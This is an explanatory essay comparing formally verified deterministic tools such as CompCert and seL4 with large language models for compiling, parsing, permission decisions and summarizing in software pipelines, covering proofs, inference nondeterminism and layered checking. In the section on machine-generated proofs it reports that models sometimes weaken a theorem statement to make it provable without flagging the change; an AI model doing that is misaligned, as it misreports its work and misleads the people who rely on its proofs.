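# When verified deterministic tools should replace learned models in software pipelines

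## What is being compared

A software pipeline is the series of steps that turns source code into a running product and then each user's request into a result. For most of the history of computing, fixed programs did every step by following rules that programmers had written. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do many of the same steps. An LLM is a learned model, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. Engineers disagree about which kind of component to use at a step where a wrong result costs money or gives a stranger access to someone's account.

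### A web service with four steps

Suppose a shop runs a web service where customers look up their orders and complain about them. Its programmers write the service in C, a language processors cannot execute directly, so they first compile it, which means translating it into the processor's own instructions. When a customer sends a message, the service parses it, which means working out from a string of characters what the customer is asking for. It then decides whether the customer has permission. If the message contains a free-text complaint, the service also writes a two-line summary for the support staff.

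A conventional compiler such as gcc translates code by rules, and the C standard defines what the translated program may do. A learned model can attempt the same job. In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs the C code for 20 small tasks, such as multiplying matrices and rotating images, and asked for assembly language, the readable form of processor instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models in their main comparison, succeeded in about 28% of attempts on an Intel server and 35% on an Apple laptop. Those models date from 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey from January 2026, still described LLM compilation as preliminary and behind existing compilers.

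For the parsing step, a fixed parser accepts only messages that fit a grammar, such as an action followed by an order number. A model could also handle "the blue one never came, order 1182 I think". This flexibility is more useful when the input is messy. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 5,680 badly scanned invoices in hundreds of layouts. A program made only of fixed text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields right, such as the invoice number and the total, while an LLM got 80.0%. A shop that designs its own order form can avoid most of this mess.

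A permission is usually a rule that a fixed program evaluates. For example, a customer may open an order only if the same customer placed it. In *LLMAC*, Zisad (2026) instead trained a small LLM on examples of allowed and denied requests in a homework-marking system. The model made the right decision 98.5% of the time and gave a one-sentence explanation with each decision. The "right" decisions came from a program that evaluated seven written policies and therefore scores 100% by construction, so the model's result is less impressive than it sounds. The rule-based systems that Zisad used for comparison scored between 14.5% and 58.5%, but they evidently did not encode all seven policies.

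Some permissions have no such rule. For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked smartphone users to describe their privacy preferences in a few sentences, then had LLMs decide which apps could use resources such as the camera and contacts. The LLMs agreed with the majority of users on up to 86% of the tasks. Groschupp and colleagues could not score the LLMs against ideal decisions, which they regard as unobtainable.

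Summarizing the complaint is harder still for a fixed program. It could copy the first sentence, or look for words like "late" and "broken" and fill in a template. An LLM can write that the second parcel arrived damaged and the customer wants a replacement, which is what the support staff need to know. But nobody has written a rule that can decide, for any possible complaint, whether a summary is right.

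### What a proof establishes

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, against which someone can check it. A program is correct when it meets its specification. Take a function called Abs, which should turn any whole number *x* into its absolute value *y*, so that 3 stays 3 and −3 becomes 3. The beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, starts from this specification:

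*y* ≥ 0

It looks reasonable, but a program that returns 0 for every input meets it. So does one that always returns 7. The guide ends up with something stronger:

*y* ≥ 0 and (*y* = *x* or *y* = −*x*)

For *x* = −3, the part in brackets allows only 3 and −3, and the first part rules out −3. Every other input also has exactly one permitted answer.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification for every input the proof covers. The obvious program for Abs returns −*x* when *x* is negative and *x* otherwise, so the proof has two cases. If *x* is negative, then −*x* is positive, and the specification allows it. If *x* is zero or more, the program returns a number that is not negative, and the specification allows that too. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs, whereas a test checks only the inputs that someone tried.

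Proofs about real programs run to many thousands of lines, so people use another program, a proof checker, to check them. In Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing and mechanically checking proofs), the checker is a small kernel that does nothing else. Bugs in the tools that search for a proof don't make the proof less trustworthy, because the kernel checks whatever they find. A component that comes with such a machine-checked proof is a verified component.

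The proof about Abs holds for Dafny's integers, which have no size limit. Java's ordinary integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the smallest has no positive counterpart, and Java's absolute-value function returns a negative number for it. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a proposal for a version that raises an error instead, calls this "surprising, but true". Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a similar error in a search routine that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested for a well-known textbook. The routine failed on very large lists because the sum of two positions could exceed the largest integer the machine could hold.

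A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean: the proof checker, the model of the machine, the specification and any unverified code. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, the trusted base of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware itself. seL4's developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions before the proof checker, and that seems right. A proof checker also cannot catch a wrong specification. The Lean manual warns that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended.

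### Deterministic, correct, verified, explainable

Arguments about LLMs often treat these four properties as one. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. LLMs usually do not, because the software that runs them picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, an essay by a programmer, a small model repeats the same one-sentence robot story at temperature zero. Some variation can remain even at that setting, mainly because a server's load affects how it groups requests, and the grouping slightly changes the arithmetic. Trooskens and colleagues measured 95% repeatability at temperature zero. *LLM-42* (2026) offers a way to remove this variation for only the requests that need it.

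Repeatability does not make the answers better. A repeatable model that misreads "I don't want a refund" as a refund request will do so every time it gets that message. Similarly, a compiler with a bug turns the same source into the same wrong instructions on every build.

Even agreement between different models is weak evidence of correctness. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, the security firm Trail of Bits describes asking three leading models to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to a number. All three wrote the same program, and none pointed out that it behaves differently at the largest C integer, where the C standard leaves the result undefined but Python produces a bigger number. The translation is technically defensible, since undefined behaviour permits any result. But if the rest of the codebase relied on the number wrapping round to a negative value, as it does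 with some compilers, all three translations would be wrong in the same way.

A program can also be correct without being deterministic. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* describes a hypothetical compiler that randomly chooses which of the processor's registers (small storage slots) should hold each value. Every build would be different but would still do what the source says. The output of real build tools can vary too. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* counts a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source, environment and instructions can recreate it bit for bit. The tools for the Go language reached that standard only in August 2023, after their developers removed ten sources of variation, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026).

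Most working software is correct, at least on the inputs it receives, without being verified. The Abs program computed absolute values before anyone proved that it did. The program that always returns 0 is verified against the weak specification but does not compute absolute values.

Explanations are the easiest of the four to misidentify, because a restatement of the rule can look like one. In one of Zisad's published examples, the model refuses to let user3 submit a file called "hw1_by_user3" and gives the reason "Homework already submitted or user not the author." This restates the rule without telling user3 which condition failed. The model attaches a sentence to every decision, so its wrong decisions presumably come with equally fluent ones. With a fixed rule, an engineer can point to the line of code that produced the refusal. A proof that software is correct does not automatically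 explain its decisions either. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that the 2009 proof of seL4 took 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. A machine can check all of that without anyone learning why the kernel turned down a particular request.

### Where the model sits

"Using an LLM" for a step can mean three different arrangements. In the simplest, the model runs inside the product. Every time a customer opens an order, the service sends the request to the model and acts on the answer. Any mistake reaches the customer directly, as does any trick an attacker hides in the text.

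A model can also translate at build time, taking the compiler's place, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Its output goes into the product without anyone reading it, as a compiler's does. Customers' requests then run on that output and never reach the model.

A model can also write code that is checked separately and then runs without the model. Trooskens and colleagues built such a system for office workflows. An LLM writes a short function once, and the function must pass a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison with known right answers before it goes live. On 400 test tasks, the comparison stopped 16 functions that ran without errors but returned wrong values. The system also costs less than a live model after about 17 requests, because writing the code took 9,600 tokens (the word fragments by which providers price LLM use) and each request to a live model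 took 552. These tests and scans give much less assurance than a proof.

Using a learned model to write a tool is easily confused with using the model as the tool. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by a developer of Lean, Anthropic had a team of AI agents (LLMs that carry out long tasks by operating software) write a 100,000-line C compiler in early 2026. The work took two weeks and cost less than $20,000, and the compiler can boot Linux. A company that used this compiler would be running an ordinary program at the compile step rather than a learned model, although nobody has proved that program correct.

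Many real steps mix the arrangements. Trooskens and colleagues give the example of a health insurer deciding whether to pay for a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and weight loss. An LLM reads the patient's notes and fills in four values: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood-sugar reading, the body mass index (BMI), and whether earlier treatments failed. Fixed code then approves the request if the patient has diabetes, or has a BMI of at least 30 and earlier treatments have failed. The code passes an implausible blood-sugar reading to a person. An auditor can trace every approval to a line of code. But if the model misreads a BMI of 28 as 32, the number looks plausible, and the code can approve a request it should have refused.

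### Three engineering views and a claim about AI risk

Trail of Bits represents engineers who want a deterministic tool wherever the right answer is defined. A compiler may rearrange a program but must preserve its meaning, and any failure to do so is a bug that someone can report and fix. By the same reasoning, an LLM that assembles the shop's service should use a ready-made login module instead of writing one. The strongest example is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof.

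Others would let the learned model do the step. They point to inputs too messy for a grammar, such as the invoices, and preferences too loose for a rule, such as those about the phone permissions. Some go further, including Zhang and colleagues, who hope that LLMs will eventually replace whole compilers and spare engineers much of the work of supporting each new language and processor.

Kleppmann, a computer scientist, expects the model to write both the program and a proof that it meets its specification, a practice now known as vericoding. Nonsense from the model would not matter, because the proof checker would reject it and the model would have to try again. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* takes the same position and would trust only a kernel of a few thousand lines. The specification then becomes the difficult part.

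The claim about AI risk is separate from all of these. It is that the world would be safer if people deployed narrow, verified tools instead of powerful general models. This is related to an older idea called tool AI, which refers to systems that return answers for people to use and do not pursue goals of their own. An engineer can prefer gcc to an LLM at the compile step without having an opinion on whether anyone should build the LLM.

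## The case for the deterministic tool

Trail of Bits argues that C compilers gave programmers less control but in exchange had to preserve a program's meaning (semantic preservation), which LLMs are not required to do. It was responding to several people at a conference for AI engineers in New York, who argued that programmers who distrust LLM-written code are repeating the mistake of the assembly programmers who resisted C forty years ago because it gave them less control.

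The function that adds 1 to a number is about the smallest case where a change in overflow behaviour matters. The three models that missed the change were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all leading models in late 2025. Newer models may well mention it. But even a perfect model could not be sure of the right translation, because that depends on what the original programmer expected to happen at overflow, which the code doesn't record.

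The developers of a fixed translator can specify once, in writing, how to handle such a case. CompCert, the verified C compiler described in Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, uses a formal definition of C in which signed overflow wraps round, so 2,147,483,647 + 1 is −2,147,483,648. Under that definition, the three Python translations are wrong.

### CompCert's theorem

Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, built CompCert for critical embedded software such as the programs that run in aircraft. Its theorem needs a little notation. *S* is a source program and *C* is a compiled one. *Comp*(*S*) = OK(*C*) means that the compiler accepted *S* and produced *C* instead of reporting an error. *S* ⇓ *B* means that *S* runs with observable behaviour *B*, which consists of the program's inputs and outputs in order, and whether it finishes, runs forever or goes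 wrong. A program goes wrong when it attempts an undefined operation that could crash it, such as reading past the end of an array. Wrong is the set of all such behaviours. The theorem is:

for all *S*, *C* and *B* ∉ Wrong: *Comp*(*S*) = OK(*C*) ∧ *S* ⇓ *B* ⟹ *C* ⇓ *B*

In words, if the compiler turns *S* into *C* without reporting an error, and *S* does *B* without going wrong, then *C* does *B* too. The assembly language is deterministic in Leroy's model, so *C* does nothing else.

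This rules out miscompilation, where a compiler silently produces a program that behaves differently from its source. The compiler can still fail to compile a program. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, and only ordinary testing can show that CompCert accepts the programs people need. The compiled program may also behave better than its source. For example, CompCert can remove a division by zero if the program never uses the result.

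### Proving one pass

CompCert works in 15 passes, each with its own proof. One of them, constant propagation, does arithmetic in advance wherever the compiler can already tell what the numbers will be. (The simplest form of this is called constant folding.) Take a program in which the user supplies *n*:

1. *x* = 40
2. *y* = *x* + 2
3. *z* = *y* + *n*
4. print *z*

The pass first analyses the program, recording a known value or "unknown" for each variable at each line. Just before line 2, *x* is 40. Just before line 3, *y* is 42 and *n* is unknown. The pass then rewrites line 2 as *y* = 42 and changes line 3 to add the constant 42 to *n*.

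To show that this is safe, Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, compares the original program and the rewritten one as they run side by side. Say that the two programs match at some moment if they have reached the same line, every variable and memory cell holds the same value in both, and those values agree with the analysis. Any value agrees with "unknown". The proof then has three parts:

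- The programs match at the start, since the analysis marks every variable as unknown there.
- If they match and the original takes one step, the rewritten program can take one step with the same input or output, after which they match again.
- If they match when the original finishes, the rewritten program finishes with the same result.

Nearly all the work is in the middle part, which needs a case for each kind of instruction. At line 2, the original program computes *x* + 2 and stores the result in *y*. The programs match before this line, so *x* does hold 40 and *y* becomes 42. The rewritten program stores 42 in *y* directly. Both programs are now at line 3 with the same values, and the analysis predicted *y* = 42, so they match again. The real proof covers any operation and operands by showing that the compiler's arithmetic gives the same answer as the running program's.

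The programs match at the start and every step keeps them matched, so by induction they produce the same output however long they run. Leroy calls this a lock-step simulation. Passes that add or remove instructions need a looser version, where one step of the original can correspond to several steps of the new program or to none. That version also requires showing that the original can't keep running forever while the new program takes no steps.

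Suppose the pass used integers of unlimited size, as Python does. The compiler would compute 2,147,483,647 + 1 as 2,147,483,648, but CompCert defines addition modulo 2³², which gives −2,147,483,648. The proof's case for addition would then fail, and the proof assistant would reject the proof. The three models made this same mistake, and the proof assistant would catch it even if nobody thought to test that number.

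For some passes, Leroy proves a checker correct instead of the pass. One example is register allocation, which decides which variables go into the processor's few registers. Unproved code computes an allocation. A small proved program then checks, among other things, that no two variables in use at the same time share a register, and compilation stops if any check fails. Checking each output of an untrusted translator is called translation validation. It makes sense when a good answer is much easier to check than to find.

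### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem only covers programs without undefined behavior. If the shop's service reads past the end of an array when a message is too long, the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about what the compiled service will do with that message. CompCert also preserves logic errors, so if a permission rule in the source code lets every customer open every order, the compiled program will too.

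Observable behaviour does not include running time or memory use. Running time matters in cryptography because an attacker who can measure how long an operation takes can sometimes work out the secret key. Programmers therefore write code that takes the same time for every input, but a compiler could undo that and still satisfy CompCert's theorem. Trail of Bits has built extensions to LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, to keep the running time constant. For memory, according to *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019), the theorem for CakeML, another verified compiler, requires the source and compiled programs to agree only until the compiled one runs out of memory.

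According to the CompCert manual, the proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimizations. The unproved parts include some early simplifications of the source, and the assembler and linker that produce the final file. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) identifies another unproved part, the code that expands certain operations, such as copying a block of memory, into real instructions.

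CompCert's guarantee also depends on the tools behind its proof. The developers wrote most of CompCert in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, which converts it into a conventional language, OCaml, so that it can run. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examine how these tools could fail. They cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, but think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would exploit one by accident in a way that both inspection and testing missed. They know of no bug in the conversion that makes CompCert miscompile. CompCert itself has had bugs, some of which could have produced wrong code without warning. Leroy worries most about the formal definitions of C and of the assembly language, since a proof that relies on wrong definitions is not much use. These definitions are small compared with the whole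 compiler, so experts can at least read and test them.

These gaps are real, but an engineer who uses CompCert can list what still needs checking, which nobody can do for an LLM that translates C.

### What a fixed rule offers

The theorem begins with "for all *S*", so it applies to programs that nobody has written yet. A model that translated 999 of 1,000 test programs correctly could still get the next one wrong, and its user would have to check every translation because nothing marks the bad ones. Suppose someone has also proved that the C code for the shop's service never shows an order to a customer who didn't place it. A compiler bug could make that proof false of the compiled program. With CompCert, any such property of the source's observable behaviour also holds for the compiled program. Leroy notes that developers of critical software who lacked this guarantee sometimes turned off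 all optimizations and read through the assembly code by hand.

Errors in fixed translators are also easier to repair. Writing for Runtime Verification, a company that proves properties of software, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that developers who fix a faulty translation rule can repair the whole class of translations that use it. If a compiler's rule for folding additions gets overflow wrong, one correction fixes every folded addition in every program built from then on. When an LLM makes the same mistake, an engineer can correct that translation, but the model may repeat the mistake in the next file. A new prompt or more training might make it rarer, but nobody could say which inputs would still trigger it. The disadvantage of a fixed translator is that a faulty rule affects every program that uses it until someone notices, and programs already in use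 stay wrong until someone rebuilds them. Still, a mistake that happens every time is easier to reproduce and test for.

Deterministic tools are also easier to audit. An investigator with the source code and the same version of the compiler can recreate the program and trace a strange instruction to the rule that produced it. The output of an LLM behind a commercial service may not be reproducible even at temperature zero because, as Trail of Bits notes, model updates change it. A team could make the output reproducible by keeping its own copy of a model and controlling the remaining sources of variation, but it would still have no rule to inspect.

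Finally, proofs about separate parts can be combined into a proof about the whole. If two passes each preserve a program's behaviour, running one after the other does too, and by repeating this argument CompCert's developers get from 15 separate proofs to one theorem about the whole compiler. By contrast, fifteen steps that are each right 99% of the time, with independent errors, give a correct result only 86% of the time. Combining proofs requires each pass to guarantee exactly what the next one assumes, so each of CompCert's intermediate languages needed its own formal definition.

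### Code that nobody reviews

Regulators already accept a version of this argument. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to show that their code matches its design, which normally takes a lot of reviewing and testing. When a tool generates the code, developers can skip some of the checks on its output if the tool is qualified under a companion standard, DO-330. Qualification rests on evidence of how the tool's developers specified, built and tested it, rather than on a mathematical proof. The most demanding of the five qualification levels, TQL-1, is for tools that could introduce an error into the most critical software.

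The best-known example is probably SCADE, in which engineers design control software as a formal model and a generator called KCG turns the model into source code. Ansys, which sells SCADE, supplies the evidence needed to qualify KCG at TQL-1. Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C*, a guide to European space standards, explains that users don't have to verify the generated code, but they must not edit it. They review and test the model instead. Companies can also build their own tools. Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017) describes a generator that Thales qualified one level lower, at TQL-2, for an avionics project.

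These generators produce source code, which must still be compiled. Ansys offers a kit that tests the customer's compiler on a representative sample of generated code. CompCert can now provide stronger assurance. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had been qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72, two regional airliners. For the first time, developers of critical avionics software could claim certification credit for using a compiler. Such credit lets them drop, reduce or automate specific DO-178C objectives, according to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*. The qualification came 18 years after CompCert's first public release, and the project calls it a huge effort.

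*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how Framatome turns diagrams into machine code for the nuclear power plant safety systems it makes. Engineers draw a diagram by connecting blocks from a menu of over 100 types, and a generator turns the diagram into C. A separate program, which shares no source code with the generator, checks that the C contains the same blocks with the same connections, and that each block runs before the blocks that use its result. CompCert compiles the code only if all these checks pass, and nobody may intervene along the way.

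The generated code contains long runs of memory copies, which CompCert handled slowly and, at the last stage, with unproved code. Berard and Kreckel replaced most of that unproved code with a proved version. In a test on real hardware, this and a small change to the generator made the input-copying functions 1.9 times as fast on average. The improvements are not yet in the product, but they show that the unproved part of a verified tool can shrink over time. Framatome still tests the complete system, and Berard and Kreckel say that no proof about the toolchain will make this testing unnecessary. In their view, such a proof is useful because it shows that the running code does what the diagram says, which justifies trusting simulations and other analyses of the diagram.

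### What seL4 cost

seL4 is the classic example of how much work verification can take. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs can use what. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as a formal specification requires. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could use and 11 were specific to seL4. They estimated that proving a similar kernel would take 6 person-years. The CompCert compiler took less work, about 3 person-years when Leroy described it, but 76% of its 42,000 lines of Coq were proof and only 14% were the compiler itself.

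This is hard to compare with the cost of conventional certification. The 2009 paper uses a rule of thumb of $10,000 a line, or $87 million for seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives the same rule as $1,000 a line on its website, or $8.7 million. Even the lower figure might exceed the cost of 25 person-years, the group's total for seL4, but the tenfold difference makes the comparison too unreliable for budgeting.

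Changing verified code takes extra work because the proof must be updated too. When the team added a system call that batched several existing ones, programming it took a day and updating the proof took less than a week. Another change touched under 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, which took about a person-year to repair. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team was by then maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications. That much upkeep is tolerable for a kernel but would be unworkable for the shop's order page, which might change every week.

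Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and work on a version for another processor had turned up before the main verification effort began. Many were typos or simple oversights, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The finished proof shows that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. One of those assumptions was originally that the compiler worked correctly. The 2014 work removed it by using an automatic tool to prove that the compiled kernel matches the C code, which is another use of translation validation. The new result connects to the old proof, so the team did not have to redo 11 person-years of work.

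### The steps that have no tool

Verified tools exist for only a few pipeline steps, and at these prices most steps will never get one. The shop can download CompCert and seL4, but nobody sells a verified component for its refund rules.

Much other software depends on the existing verified tools, which partly justifies the work of proving them correct. Every C program needs a compiler, so the effort that went into CompCert's proof can be spread across all its users. A deterministic tool for the refund rules doesn't need a proof on the scale of seL4's. Twenty lines of ordinary code, with tests, give the shop a rule it can read and repair, though they don't guarantee that the code is correct.

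Machine-checked proofs are getting much faster to produce. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a proof for one pass of CertiRocq, a verified compiler for functional programs, that a developer had abandoned because it would have taken too long. In February 2026 the developer gave the job to Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and about four days later had a complete machine-checked proof of 7,800 lines. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The developer wrote none of the proof code but explained the reasoning in plain language when the agent got stuck. The agent could also imitate the earlier proof, which made the task easier than starting from nothing. People still have to read the theorem, because models sometimes weaken a statement to make it provable without flagging the change.

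This answer relies on LLMs only to build the tool, so it doesn't weaken the case for deterministic tools. If a pass that used to take months now takes days, many more steps are worth the effort, starting with those that many people share and that rarely change. But faster proofs don't help with a step that nobody can specify, such as summarizing the shop's complaints.

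## The case for letting a learned model do the step

Many engineers would put a model's output straight into the product once it has passed some tests and a review. They often defend this by comparing LLMs with compilers. Haldar's *LLMs are compilers* describes an LLM as a compiler that translates English into a high-level programming language. Compilers got good enough that hardly anyone needed to program in assembly, and Haldar thinks prompts are now replacing today's languages in the same way. A programmer at an online shop would write "let customers cancel an order until it ships" and rarely read the resulting code, just as C programmers rarely read assembly.

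The usual retort is that compilers are deterministic and LLMs are not. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, calls this "not even wrong".

### Making a model repeatable

A compiler that picked registers at random would still be a good compiler, and engineers now know how to make an LLM repeatable, so repeatability doesn't separate compilers from LLMs.

Most of an LLM's variation comes from choosing tokens at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes that part by always taking the most probable token, but some variation remains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open model given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

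Rounding can make an LLM's output differ between runs on the same input. Computers store most fractional numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, each sum rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. An LLM does a huge number of such sums for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after that token may differ too.

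A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The rounding in one user's result can therefore change with the number of other requests. People often attribute this variation to the many cores of a graphics chip finishing their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this explanation is mostly wrong, since the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

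Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. On a smaller model, a test job took 42 seconds with these kernels instead of the usual 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how the developers of SGLang, a popular program for running LLMs, built on this work in September 2025 to offer a repeatable mode. *LLM-42* reports that a single request for repeatable output still cut a server's total output by 56%, because the ten ordinary requests in the same batch had to use the slower kernels too.

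That slowdown has since shrunk a lot. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that many fast kernels already add in a fixed order, and that output varies because the server chooses between kernels according to the batch. By fixing only those choices, they made output repeatable while adding 4% to 17% to the time per token. The repeatable modes they compared it with took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. The guarantee holds only while the server's hardware, software and settings stay the same. The rest of the server must also behave consistently. *Vosti* (2026) points out that repeatable kernels can't make up for a server that feeds them different input between runs.

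Defenders of learned models are right that nondeterminism should not be the critics' main complaint. *Nondeterminism's not the problem* agrees, but it rejects the comparison with compilers because programming languages have semantics and prompts do not. Programmers can rely on the 892-page Java specification to tell them what a Java program will do, but prompts have no such specification. Trail of Bits gives the example of "add error handling to this function", which could mean catching exceptions, checking the inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log. A repeatable model would choose the same meaning every time, but the programmer would still have to read the code to find out which. The model would also be repeatable only for identical prompts, so adding "please" could produce a different program.

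Someone could give prompts a precise meaning, but according to the essay, they would then start to look like a programming language, and people would be back to writing code by hand. The freedom that makes prompts convenient also leaves the result unspecified. Repeatability is still worth a 4% penalty when an engineer needs to reproduce a failure.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Haldar's main argument would hold even if nobody could make a model's output repeatable. Engineers have long built reliable systems out of unreliable components. The internet often loses packets of data, for example, and the computers at either end detect the gaps and resend the missing packets. Haldar would treat LLMs the same way, with clear written specifications, tests of the output, and feedback, including from people, until the code passes. Programming suits this approach because a developer can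 run the code and compare the result with the expected one.

Haldar also lists parts of ordinary computing that already behave unpredictably, such as caches, garbage collection (the automatic recovery of unused memory) and programs that run several threads at once. Caches and garbage collection are weaker comparisons because they mostly affect how long a program takes, while an LLM's variation can change the answer. Threads are a better comparison, since bad timing between them can corrupt data and programmers have to add locks to prevent it.

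How far checking can make up for an unreliable model depends on whether the checks miss the same errors. Suppose the shop's model makes 100 errors in a year, and the shop has two checks, a set of automatic tests and a human reviewer, each of which misses 10% of errors. The tests let 10 errors through. If the reviewer's misses have nothing to do with the tests' misses, the reviewer catches 9 of those 10 on average, and 1 reaches customers. If the reviewer overlooks exactly what the tests overlook, all 10 reach customers and the review has achieved nothing. In general:

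share of errors that get through = 10% × (chance that the reviewer misses an error the tests have missed)

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and do so independently, 1% of errors get through both. If they miss the same errors, 10% get through. If the second check misses half of the errors that the first one missed, 5% get through, five times what a team would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. A third independent check with the same miss rate would reduce the 1% to 0.1%, but a third check that misses the same errors as the other two would leave the 10% unchanged.

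A model that checks code is likely to miss some of the same things as the model that wrote it. Tomassetti, in *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler*, warns that tests are less informative when the tool that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Suppose the shop gives customers 30 days from delivery to return an item, and the model misreads this as 30 days from purchase. Its code refuses a return on day 31 after purchase, and its test checks for that refusal, so the test passes. Asking a different model to review the code may not help much either, since all three models that translated the overflow example left out the same thing. Tomassetti has no figure for how often code and tests are wrong together, so a team that multiplies its miss rates is guessing that the errors are independent.

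Human reviewers are more independent, but they get worse as the amount of code grows. Tomassetti describes a "review cliff", where a twenty-line prompt produces five thousand lines of code and nobody can read the code as fast as the model writes it. If the reviewer misses 60% of errors in a change that size, 6% of errors get through even when the checks are fully independent.

The comparison with the internet also overlooks how much easier it is to check packets than code. A computer can detect nearly all damaged packets with a short calculation, but nobody has a calculation for whether a new cache belongs in a particular part of a program, or whether the next developer will understand it. Tomassetti notes that if such checks were easy and reliable, developers would have automated them long before LLMs. Haldar's principle is sound, but it helps with LLMs only to the extent that someone has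 a working check that doesn't make the same mistakes as the model.

### Steps that nobody has defined

A check needs a right answer to compare with, and nobody has written one down for much of what software teams do. Defenders of models see this as a reason to use them. A compiler can't act on the instruction "add error handling to this function", and fixed text patterns did far worse than an LLM on the scanned invoices. If the realistic alternative is a tool that rejects most of its input, or no tool at all, a model that is usually right is a big improvement.

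The same argument applies to some of the work around compilers. *The New Compiler Stack*, which covers 159 studies, credits LLMs with broadening what compilers can do, making them easier to develop, and finding new ways to optimize programs. Its examples include translating ordinary C into CUDA, a language for graphics chips, and programs into hardware descriptions.

The right response to a request also depends on circumstances that no grammar covers. Tomassetti points out that an ugly, local fix may be right for a demo that has to work at three o'clock but wrong for a component that has to last twenty years. A tool that accepts ordinary language can at least take such circumstances into account.

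A learned model has to be told what a task requires, but developers usually leave requirements they take for granted out of the prompt, and models are not very good at inferring them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a test in which maintainers of open-source projects set the criteria for accepting a change to their code. A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero. When the test came out in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, says that models still struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints. Defenders of learned models make their strongest case for loosely defined work, where models also have the most trouble.

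Rejecting input can be useful too. If a customer writes "the blue one never came, order 1182 I think", a fixed parser reports an error, and the shop can ask the customer to choose from a list of recent orders. A model might go ahead with order 1182 when the customer meant 1128. A good model would often return a clarifying question instead, but the shop can't count on it.

Some steps look undefined only because nobody has written down the rule. A shop's staff, for example, may know exactly when they give refunds. Tomassetti proposes that a person and an LLM work out a short, precise description of such a rule in a language designed for the subject. A person can then review the description, and a fixed generator can produce the code from it.

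### One model improves many steps

Deterministic tools are developed one at a time. CompCert took many years to be adopted for an airliner, and it only compiles C. A better LLM can improve the complaint summaries, the invoice reading and the code all at once. Proponents also point out that compilers were distrusted and flawed at first. In *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, Haldar recalls how strongly programmers resisted them in the 1950s. Das (2025), who is more hesitant about AI than Haldar, admits that most of the complaints about LLM-written code would also have applied to early compilers, which produced inefficient and buggy code before they improved.

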